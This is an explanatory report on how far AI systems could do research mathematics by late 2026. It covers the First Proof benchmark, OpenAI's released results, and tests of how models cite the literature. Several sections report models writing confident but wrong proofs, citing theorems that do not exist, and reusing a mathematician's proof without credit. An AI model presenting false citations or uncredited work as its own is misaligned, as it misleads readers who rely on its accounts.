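In February 2026, First Proof released ten lemmas from its organisers' own research. The organisers had proved each lemma in at most five pages but had not published the proofs. Anyone could work on the problems for a week, using any AI system and any amount of human help, before the organisers released their proofs. The organisers did not grade the entries, so the counts of correct answers come from informal discussion among mathematicians.

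The two leading systems solved about five and six of the ten problems, and up to eight between them. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences gives a more cautious total of at least six for all entrants combined. It is unclear how much the systems did alone, because OpenAI passed its model's answers to ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems its staff chose the best of a few attempts.

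Publicly available models did much worse. When the organisers tried some, the models wrote a confident proof for every problem, but only two proofs were correct, Scientific American reported. For one of those two problems, a nearly identical proof already existed. For another problem, an archived copy of its author's website contained a sketch of the proof, but the models could not fill in the gaps.

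### Two rounds with referees

For the June round, the organisers ran every test themselves. They asked mathematicians for problems that needed a nonstandard idea and had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. The contributors first tried their problems on several public models for up to 30 minutes each, and the organisers dropped two that turned out to follow quickly from known results. None of the models solved any of the ten remaining problems.

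Four AI systems then had 24 hours to work on all ten problems without human help. Thirty referees marked the anonymous solutions as they would for a journal, with at least two referees per solution. Abouzaid and colleagues counted a solution as a pass if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. According to Nature, this was the first test in which mathematicians formally graded solutions to research-level problems that were absent from the training data.

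In one of the June problems, each shareholder of a company votes yes independently with probability p. The problem is to find the values of p for which the yes voters have at least a probability p of owning at least a fraction p of the company, however the shares are divided. With one shareholder, the probability is exactly p. But if p is 0.4 and three people own a third each, at least two must vote yes to reach 40% of the shares. The probability of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so p = 0.4 does not work.

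Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed this problem, had proved that every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ works, and suspected that every p up to 1/3 does too. ProofCouncil, a harness built mainly at ETH Zurich, showed that every value between 1/3 and 1 fails except 1/2. It also proved that 1/k works for every positive whole number k, and that 2/k works for every whole number k of at least 6. The referees thought the result about 2/k was new. Nobody has fully solved the problem yet.

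In October, First Proof's organisers allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and tested five systems. About 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The correctness scale ran from −1 to 1, and a system that submitted nothing scored 0, so a wrong proof could score lower than no proof. The organisers counted a solution as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

The table combines the June results with those First Proof (2026) announced in October. The October counts for MerLean and Siege come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), and the models come from First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

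| Round | System | Main model | Problems solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| June | GPT-5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| June | Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 9 | $1,888 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
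| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | Not in the announcement |
| October | Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | Not in the announcement |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | About $2,000 |

Seven problems were each solved by at least one system in June, and all ten were in October. Two June scores may be too low. Errors on OpenAI's servers stopped ProofCouncil from submitting one solution, which is why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system "six or seven" out of ten. Technical faults also disrupted Momus.

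### What the extra money bought

The UCLA harness cost about 41 times as much to run as GPT-5.5 Pro, the model inside it, but both produced passing solutions to the same five problems. In October, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, for an extra $1,852, or more than $900 for each additional solution. A mathematician might pay that for one lemma they need, but could not always afford it for a long list of them. First Proof warns that access to computing may become a barrier to basic research.

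MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and solved fewer problems than Astra did alone, so adding a harness does not always help.

Siege submitted only five solutions, and three were correct. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, submitting an answer raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. This scoring is closer to the incentives of research than the February experiment's was, because a wrong proof wastes the reader's time. The organiser Mohammed Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that a main finding of the June round was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

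Humanize was the only entrant with an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. All its submissions contained major errors, and reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's leading model of December 2025. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

### Which problems were hard?

The time people had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether AI could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four to five months of serious effort into the work that led to their June problem about lattices (regular grids of points). Three systems submitted solutions, and referees judged two of the solutions essentially flawless.

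Larry Guth, by contrast, solved a problem in metric geometry in about two weeks, working on it a third of the time. The problem is about maps between four-dimensional boxes that do not increase the area of any surface. All four systems failed to solve it. Running ProofCouncil on it cost $951, more than on any other problem. ProofCouncil proved some new preliminary results but did not find the most novel idea in Guth's proof.

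Another June problem asked whether a certain space, built from ways of joining the letters of a word, can always be shrunk to a point. Sucharit Sarkar and two coauthors had spent two or three hours trying to prove part of this before looking for a counterexample, which they found immediately. All four AI systems also found counterexamples.

The systems tended to do best when a problem resembled one already solved. Richard Schwartz contributed a variant of his own theorem about how short a paper Möbius band can be. He had worked on the original on and off for about four years, but thought a good graduate student who knew his solution could solve the variant fairly quickly. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof, often with little or no credit to him.

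Resemblance to earlier work does not explain every success. On a June problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ProofCouncil used a different method from the human authors and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. The authors had needed four to five weeks and a team with the right mix of expertise.

### What First Proof leaves out

First Proof tests only one part of research. For each problem, somebody has already chosen the question, stated it precisely and found a proof of at most 12 pages, so the test excludes unsolved problems and those that need longer proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposals for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

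The June selection also removed problems that were too easy for AI. The lemmas that come up in a mathematician's everyday work would include some that a public model could prove in half an hour, so the June scores probably understate how often AI would be useful for that work.

Ten problems are also very few. If the October problems were a random sample of similar ones, nine correct answers would be consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%, and seven with anything from 35% to 93%. Each round had new problems, so some of the apparent progress could come from an easier set. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), an essay addressed to mathematicians, suggests that First Proof probably gives them the most comprehensive picture available, but that it has not run long enough to support meaningful extrapolation.

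### Tests that check only the answer

Two other tests use research-level problems with a definite final answer that a program can check. This makes them easier to mark than First Proof, but they do not measure whether a system can write a correct proof.

Riemann-Bench has 25 private problems, many of which took their authors weeks to solve. Two experts had to solve each problem from scratch before it was included. In *Riemann-Bench*, Garre, Knutsen and colleagues (2026) gave each model 100 tries at every problem, with access to search and programming tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 shared the highest average score, 6%, and GPT-5.2 scored 2%, although models of the same generation had near-perfect scores on some school contests and gold-medal results at the IMO.

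Scores on FrontierMath, a set of problems from the research group Epoch AI, have risen since it appeared in 2024, when the best models solved under 2% of the whole set. Garre and colleagues cite a 2026 score of 48% on Tier 4, the hardest level, for a Google system called AI co-mathematician.

Garre and colleagues concluded that research mathematics largely remained beyond AI systems, but that conclusion soon looked out of date. They tested models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the scores reflect what AI systems could do in early 2026. Later models solved both problems with known answers and problems that nobody had solved before.

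### OpenAI's results of August and October

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had solved ten major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Daniel Litt, who had listed obstacles to AI research a year earlier, called the results "a big deal", according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. When someone gave Claude Fable only the list of solved problems and asked what process could have produced it, the model first suggested that the list came from fiction about superhuman AI.

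A much larger release followed on October 6, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI attempted about 4,000 problems, so it published manuscripts on about 9% of them.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined OpenAI's release of 372 results four days after it came out. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and to have settled special cases of another 27%. The full solutions cover about 6% of all the problems attempted. About 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof, which is about 4% of all the problems attempted.

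OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive public service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, along with summaries of the model's reasoning.

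OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts it had released a day earlier because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By October 10, OpenAI had repaired another 14 papers. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for new mathematics.

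The withdrawals illustrate a risk of publishing so many connected results at once. For example, the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions claims to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other papers in the same release, so a serious mistake in either would leave a gap in the proof.

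### Four major results

OpenAI's results include answers to some of the best-known questions in their fields. All four results in this table have Lean proofs of at least their central claims.

| Problem | Origin | Answer | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | Subhash Khot, 2002 | Proof | October 6 |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Weaker form of Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis | Proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | October 6 |
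| Local smoothing conjecture | Christopher Sogge, 1991 | Proof | October 26 |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | Volker Strassen's faster method, 1969 | Exactly 9/4 | October 6 (method) and November 24 (proof that no method does better) |

In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each rule links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, it is easy to find a solution by trying each value for one variable and following the rules to the rest. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns games where a few rules must fail. With enough possible values, it is NP-hard even to distinguish games in which 99% of the rules can hold from those in which not even 1% can. NP-hard means that a fast general method would also solve a huge class of other problems that most experts believe have no such method. *OpenAI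 Math Collection* (2026) lists this result and the 9/4 method among 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science.

The exponent of matrix multiplication measures how fast the work grows when people multiply larger square tables of numbers. Doubling the width of both tables takes 8 times as many operations with the school method, but would take only about 4.8 times as many with an exponent of 9/4, once the tables are large enough. Decades of work had lowered the best known upper limit on the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI now claims that it is 9/4, which would rule out 2, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

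The local smoothing conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's model found a proof on October 18, after the main release, and the company announced it in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

The quasi-Riemann result concerns a function whose zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that this real part is always exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin region along each edge of this strip, and these regions narrow toward zero width as the imaginary part grows. The model ruled out zeros with a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8, a quarter of the strip in total.

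The error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is therefore at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, this bound is about 10¹⁴, compared with about 10⁸ under the full hypothesis. Leech and colleagues note that the result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, which suggests that it took far more than three hours of computing. A proof of the full hypothesis soon superseded the result in November.

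### How many attempts for each success?

A list of solved problems shows how often a model succeeds only if it also includes the number of attempts. OpenAI reported trying 4,000 problems and claimed to have fully solved 234, or about one in 17. If failed attempts took as much computing as successful ones, each full solution would have needed about 51 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing in total, not three. By Leech and colleagues' rough estimate, that would cost between $1,700 and $17,000, which is still well below a mathematician's annual salary.

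OpenAI's other success rates vary widely. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten August solutions, which would be a rate of 2%. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% from another earlier announcement. These rates depend heavily on which problems are on the list, since ten minor questions that nobody has seriously tried may be easier than one that experts have worked on for decades.

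Choosing problems at random removes some of this bias. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, sampled 200 papers, and took one conjecture from each. They gave each conjecture to GPT-5.6 Sol, with the full paper and access to web search. If that model did not find an answer, they passed its notes to a stronger version of it, and if necessary to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The median attempt cost about $0.40 to $1.70, depending on the model.

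The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures: 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed these answers and accepted 84% of them, so about 53% of the conjectures had an accepted answer. Jenne and colleagues warn against treating 53% as the success rate, because no experts checked the answers and the reviewer may miss the same errors as the model that wrote them.

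Many of the counterexamples also did little to advance mathematics. In the first two passes, the reviewing model classed about 60% of those it accepted as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try. One was a graph with a single point, and another was the trivial group, which has only one element. The mathematicians who posed these conjectures had probably meant to exclude such cases but forgot to say so, so the counterexamples refuted the wording and not the idea. Some of the proofs were also less original than they looked. In nine cases, a later preprint or a revised version of the original paper had already settled the conjecture.

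The models did better work on some of the conjectures that remained unresolved after the first two passes. GPT-6 Astra Pro produced 11 proofs and 6 counterexamples for the last 92, and the reviewing model judged that five of the counterexamples involved a non-obvious choice. Seven of the proofs built on the notes from earlier passes.

The remaining 75 attempts show why failures are hard to judge. The median attempt contained eight statements with proofs and gave the impression that an answer was close, but longer attempts with more proved statements were no more likely to lead to an answer in the next pass. In one case, the AI reported in a later pass that the central inequality from an earlier pass was false.

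The random sample and OpenAI's list measure different things, because a conjecture in a recent preprint may be a passing remark that its author expects someone to settle soon, while Leech and colleagues describe OpenAI's 4,000 as major open problems. This difference may also explain why more than half of the proposed answers in the random sample were counterexamples, compared with 21% of OpenAI's results. People who work on a famous conjecture for decades usually find any easy counterexamples.

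### Differences between fields

It is harder to say which fields AI does best in. The *OpenAI Math Collection* has 37 groups of results in combinatorics, almost as many as in theoretical computer science, but these counts may be high only because OpenAI tried many problems in those fields, and both have plenty of precisely stated open problems.

The same difficulty affects random samples. Most of the conjectures that Jenne and colleagues collected came from combinatorics, number theory and algebraic geometry. Several other fields, including probability and the analysis of differential equations, supplied more papers than number theory or algebraic geometry but fewer explicit conjectures. A test based on conjectures therefore gives those other fields less weight than they have in research.

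First Proof deliberately draws its problems from different fields, but with only one problem per field, a failure may reflect the problem more than the field. In June, no system gave a passing answer to any of the problems in metric geometry, tropical geometry or von Neumann algebras. Each of the October problems, which ranged from geometry and topology to statistics and dynamics, received a passing answer from at least one system.

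## Can AI systems find and use the specialist literature?

A research proof often depends on a result that someone else has proved, and that result may be a lemma deep inside one old paper. *Re²Math* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a proof in algebraic K-theory that relies at one step on a 1983 paper by Tulenbaev. The step requires that a certain kind of group can be pieced together from simpler parts. Tulenbaev's result guarantees this only over a well-behaved class of rings and only if ℓ, a number that measures the size of the group, is at least 4. Someone with the same problem and ℓ = 3 would need another theorem.

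To use such a result, a mathematician has to find it, read its exact conditions, check that they hold in the new setting, adapt the argument if they do not, and credit the author. People miss existing results too. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen et al., 2026) cites a study of more than 14,000 withdrawn preprints, 2.5% of which were withdrawn because their results were already in the literature. Some early AI "solutions" to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős also turned out to be decades old.

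### Finding the right theorem

Ordinary search engines search for papers, but a mathematician may want one lemma that a paper's title and abstract do not mention. Alexander and colleagues collected 9.2 million theorem statements, nearly all from preprints, and had a language model describe each in plain English. Their software finds the descriptions closest in meaning to a query.

To test the search tool, three mathematicians described 111 theorems from memory. The tool listed the right theorem among its first 20 results for 45.0% of the descriptions, compared with 27.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 19.8% for ChatGPT 5.2, both of which could search the web. The difference almost disappears for the top result alone (18.9% with the best version of the tool and 17.1% with Gemini), so the tool mainly helps users willing to read a list of candidates. The comparison favours the tool because the researchers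 had confirmed that every theorem was in its database. Ju and Dong describe a similar search engine, Matlas, which covers 435,000 published papers and 1,900 textbooks.

Better searching can lead to better proofs. When Alexander and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 a research question in algebraic geometry, it confidently gave a wrong answer. With access to their database, it found the relevant papers and answered correctly. This is only one example, but two larger tests also found that better search helped. In *PACE* (2026), a proof-writing agent did better on all three measures when it could read abstracts of earlier papers. *LeanSearch v2* (2026) compares ways of searching for existing Lean theorems, using the same model to write the proofs each time. The better search methods led to more finished proofs.

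A useful result is hardest to find when it is known by another name. In First Proof's June problem about shareholders, the human authors' main insight was a link to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. The conjecture concerns n real numbers whose sum is at least zero, where n is at least 4k. It gives a minimum for how many groups of k of these numbers also have a sum of at least zero. With eight numbers, at least 7 of the 28 pairs must have a sum of at least zero.

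The ProofCouncil harness arrived at a condition that was, after a trivial rescaling, a case of this conjecture, but did not recognise it as one. Abouzaid and colleagues note that if it had, it could have found the theorem by Pokrovskiy that the human authors' result relies on.

### Reading and checking the conditions

AI systems sometimes cite theorems that do not exist. For Larry Guth's June problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes, GPT-5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. The paper contains no such statement. On the shareholder problem, the same model cited published sources for a lemma that would settle a form of an open conjecture.

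An, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *QED* that even strong models, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5, produced a high percentage of faulty citations in research proofs when there was no dedicated checker, though they give no exact figure. Their own system, also called QED, has a separate agent compare each cited theorem with the exact statement in the source.

Citing a real theorem does not help if the theorem does not apply to the problem. On the June problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation, GPT-5.5 Pro needed a property to hold at every starting point, but it cited a result that guarantees the property only at almost every starting point. "Almost every" allows exceptions with a total probability of zero, and handling those exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a non-expert would find the mistake hard to isolate.

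Lyu and colleagues tested this ability directly by cutting published proofs off just before an important citation and asking models to supply a source and a theorem that would complete the step. Any suitable theorem counted, whether or not the original author had used it. The best model succeeded on 7.0% of 200 such gaps. Much more often, models returned a statement that was in the source they cited but did not complete the step. The models had to use a fixed search tool and could not browse freely, so 7% may understate what current agents can do.

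In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) found a similar weakness in eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and less capable model. They could not confirm that any citation was invented, but every proof relied on a claim the model had not justified. One proof applied a real theorem about a type of integral to a modified integral it does not cover. A program that only checked whether cited papers exist would have missed this error.

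### Adapting a proof and crediting its author

AI systems are better at adapting a known argument than at crediting it. Richard Schwartz worded his June problem about Möbius bands so that nobody could solve it just by quoting his published theorem, but three systems solved it by adapting his proof.

ProofCouncil followed Schwartz's paper almost line by line in places. It reused his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, but did not cite him. The UCLA harness reused the labels and cited two much older papers on Möbius bands, but not his. GPT-5.5 Pro cited Schwartz only as background to a different part of the proof. One referee called such an omission "pretty shocking". A journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's solution at once if a person had submitted it. All three solutions passed because First Proof's rules did not allow referees to fail a correct and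 comprehensible proof for poor citations.

In June, referees found missing or incorrect references in 9 of GPT-5.5 Pro's 10 solutions and 6 of ProofCouncil's 9. Harvard FAS notes that all the systems were instructed to cite carefully. In October, First Proof reported adequate citations in 4 of 10 solutions by GPT-6 Astra and 7 of 10 by ProofCouncil, which uses Astra. The two rounds counted faults differently, but First Proof also concluded that the leading models now cite the literature substantially better. ProofCouncil's harness may have helped further, though with so few solutions the difference between 4 and 7 could be due to chance. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that Astra could search the web during the test, so a lack of web access does not explain its poor citations.

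### The planar unit distance problem

Nobody can read more than a small part of the mathematical literature, so a system that has absorbed much of it may find connections that specialists miss. The idea is older than language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how Don Swanson, in 1986, linked research on fish oil with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, through findings about blood viscosity. No publication had directly connected the two.

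The planar unit distance problem is one example. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. A large square grid has almost 2n such pairs, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours and every pair involves two points.

Erdős improved on this by using a longer distance in the same grid. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65. If the grid shrinks by a factor of √65, these distances become 1, and there are about 8n pairs. Using 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17, instead of 65 gives each such point 32 neighbours. But more neighbours require longer distances and therefore a larger grid, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n.

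Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. He predicted that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs would be less than n raised to that exponent once n was large enough. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, was about n^(4/3).

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain why most experts believed Erdős's conjecture. For decades, nobody had improved on his grid. Timothy Gowers gives another reason. The conjecture implies a second one, about the number of different distances between points, because points with few different distances between them must repeat at least one distance many times. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had almost completely proved the second conjecture, which made the first seem likely too.

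There was also an obvious way to look for a counterexample. Will Sawin explains that one can replace the grid with the "whole numbers" of a more complicated number system. But any fixed system of the relevant kind gives exactly Erdős's result again, so there was no sign that a different system would help.

### How the counterexample works

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model found the argument in a single attempt, without human help. The proof starts by treating the point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Two points are then one unit apart if their difference has absolute value 1. One number with this property is (3 + 4i)/5, because 3² + 4² = 5². It comes from splitting a prime into factors:

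5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5

Other primes, such as 13 and 17, split the same way and give more numbers of absolute value 1. Erdős's construction in effect keeps this number system and uses more and more primes.

The OpenAI model kept a fixed set of primes and changed the number system instead. A number field is a system made by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers, which is 2 for numbers of the form a + bi. In some fields of higher degree, a single prime such as 101 splits into many factors, which come in pairs like 2 + i and 2 − i. Two options for each of f pairs give 2^f combinations. Not all of them are useful, but in the right fields the number of useful ones still grows exponentially with f.

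Numbers in such a field correspond to points in a space with f complex coordinates. The construction takes the points in a bounded region of that space and places them in the plane by keeping only one coordinate of each. The number of points also grows exponentially with f. Suppose, for illustration, that there were n = 100^f points with 2^f neighbours each. Since 2^f is about n^0.15, there would be roughly n^1.15 pairs of neighbours.

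The true gain is far smaller. The exponent in the version by Alon and colleagues is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed exponent above 1 is enough to refute the conjecture. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) is one of the works that have since tried to improve the exponent.

This growth would not occur in most sequences of fields, because the whole numbers of a field tend to spread out as its degree rises, leaving too few points in the region. The proof needs an infinite sequence in which the spreading stays limited. In the 1960s, Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build such sequences, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown that infinitely many primes can split completely in them. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the disproof that assumes only two results from the earlier literature, both from this theory.

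### What the commentators thought

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, says that to find the counterexample, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture although Erdős believed it, persist with other number fields, and know the relevant theory well. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, noted that most of it went into looking for a counterexample.

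Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build one from number fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree increase, but found this "a very scary dynamic" that often does not work out. He suggests that AI systems may be able to pursue such difficult approaches for longer without becoming overwhelmed.

Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a team with the commentators' expertise would have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the AI proof. But without that proof, nobody had a particular reason to assemble the team. She also criticises the model's paper for not properly citing closely related work. When a human author leaves out such work, colleagues assume that the author did not know it, but they cannot assume this about a model that is in some sense familiar with all of it.

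### One mathematician's technique in two distant problems

The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems from OpenAI's October release, as he recounts in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). The technique replaces a manifold, a space that may be curved, with an object from ergodic theory, which studies the long-term behaviour of changing systems. Sauer had used it with Sabine Braun in a paper on curvature, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work.

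Both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, which Sauer says "could not be farther apart". The solutions stunned him, and he called them deeply creative. A search for similar wording would probably not have led from either problem to a paper on curvature, so the model must have recognised that the method applied. Sauer concluded that mathematicians should not retreat to whatever abilities currently seem uniquely human.

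### Is it enough to combine known tools?

A common objection is that AI systems mostly combine tools people have already made. The unit distance result fits this description. Bloom notes that it introduces no powerful new geometric methods, whereas a proof of the conjecture would probably have required some. Gowers at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because a proof would have seemed to need a major new idea.

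But much of the human research that mathematicians admire also combines known tools, so the objection would count against that work too. Sauer repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and reuse them. Daniel Litt compares the disproof to Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, two famous human results with short, clever arguments. Gowers would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation.

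Wide reading helps less when the tools a problem needs do not yet exist. Litt said that well-known open problems in his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, usually need new theory, although he expected AI to affect the field before long.

To make the distinction measurable, Gowers suggests judging a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample, which is a single yes-or-no choice, though a surprising one. He guesses that the whole proof needs fairly few hints and that Guth and Katz's proof needs many more.

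If the hints amount to k yes-or-no choices, a solver without them could try all 2^k combinations. Ten choices give 1,024 combinations, which an AI system could plausibly work through even if a person would give up. Forty choices give about a trillion. A thousand times as much computing power would cover only about ten more choices.

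## Do AI systems need the mathematics that is never written down?

An AI system could read every mathematical paper and still miss some of what mathematicians know. Specialists share folklore, meaning results and methods that have no proper written source. Mathematicians also know which methods work on which problems, and they think in mental pictures, which they sketch for one another in conversation but often leave out of their papers.

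### What mathematicians leave out of their papers

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, describes a theorem that could become folklore. He considers it his best result. He found the proof while preparing his last invited conference talk, and had time only to add the statement as an informal remark at the bottom of the last slide. He hoped that a younger mathematician would write it up, but now thinks that he removed the incentive by claiming the result. The statement is public, but he has never written out the proof.

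Know-how is harder to put into a sentence. For example, a group can give rise to a von Neumann algebra, which is a system of operators. Specialists know that an argument about groups may fail for the corresponding algebras, and they learn from experience where it is likely to fail.

William Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* uses the derivative as an example of how mathematicians rely on mental pictures. It lists several ways to think about the derivative, including as a slope, a speed, the best straight-line approximation to a function, and what a curve looks like under a microscope of increasing magnification. The derivative of x² at 3 is 6. Someone who thinks of it as an approximation sees at once that 3.01² is about 9 + 6 × 0.01 = 9.06, close to the exact value of 9.0601. Someone who thinks of a microscope sees the curve straighten into a line of slope 6. Both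 pictures agree with the formal definition, but a student could learn the definition without acquiring either.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that people cannot fully state. His example was a familiar face, which people can pick out of a crowd without being able to explain how. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in a passage quoted in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026). By this definition, a specialist's sense of which method to try is probably tacit, but Bessis's theorem is not, because he could write out the proof if he took the time.

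### How understanding spreads, and how a field emptied

Thurston argued that mathematicians communicate very well within a subfield and badly outside it. One specialist can often explain a new proof to another in minutes, using gestures, drawings and sound effects. Explaining it to a room of specialists takes an hour, and the same people need hours or days to understand the 15 or 20 pages of the written version. A group in regular contact can preserve its ways of thinking for years, but newcomers who learn from the papers tend to pick up the formalism instead.

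Thurston's main example was his own early work on foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. In the 1970s he proved a series of striking theorems about them, and within a few years people began to leave the field. Some advised students to stay away because they thought he was solving all the problems. Thurston thought his papers were partly to blame, because they relied on background and insights that few readers shared. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining how he thought, and many mathematicians joined him.

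The field still had open questions. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) points out that in the 1976 paper that supposedly finished the subject, Thurston called for more work and warned that his method made the foliations hard to picture. Gaël Meigniez has since returned to Thurston's ideas and found unexpected results. On the surface of a doughnut, parallel lines can wind around forever so that each one comes arbitrarily close to every point. Meigniez showed that the layers of a foliation can do the same in a large class of spaces with four or more dimensions.

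Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had prompted Thurston's essay, questioned his account of how mathematicians learn. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they wrote that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience of informal channels. *As Thurston Says* criticises the wider habit of drawing conclusions about mathematics from a few quotations from famous people, and reviews evidence that mathematicians' opinions about their own practice vary and change. Much of the case for the importance of unwritten knowledge rests on such testimony.

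### Must a model trained on text lack this knowledge?

The argument for expecting AI systems to struggle without unwritten mathematics is that research depends on this knowledge, but models learn from text, which does not contain it.

Language models may be able to learn some unwritten mathematics from papers that never state it, much as they learn grammar from sentences without needing a list of rules. If most successful papers on a type of problem begin with the same estimate, a model can learn to begin there even though no paper recommends it. Learning what fails is harder, since a method may be missing from the literature either because it never works or because nobody has tried it.

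The literature may also contain connections that its readers haven't noticed. Bessis once invented a concept that felt like a stroke of genius, then discovered that it was essentially equivalent to an existing construction in a distant branch of mathematics. He thinks a good language model might have spotted the resemblance first. He calls the stock of such connections "the Overhang" and expects it to be gigantic.

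AI systems can also learn from their own attempts. Polanyi argued that even recognising a good problem takes some tacit sense of what will solve it. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, disagreed. He thought a solver needs only a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates, guided by rules of thumb that people can state. An AI system that writes proofs for Lean to check works in much this way.

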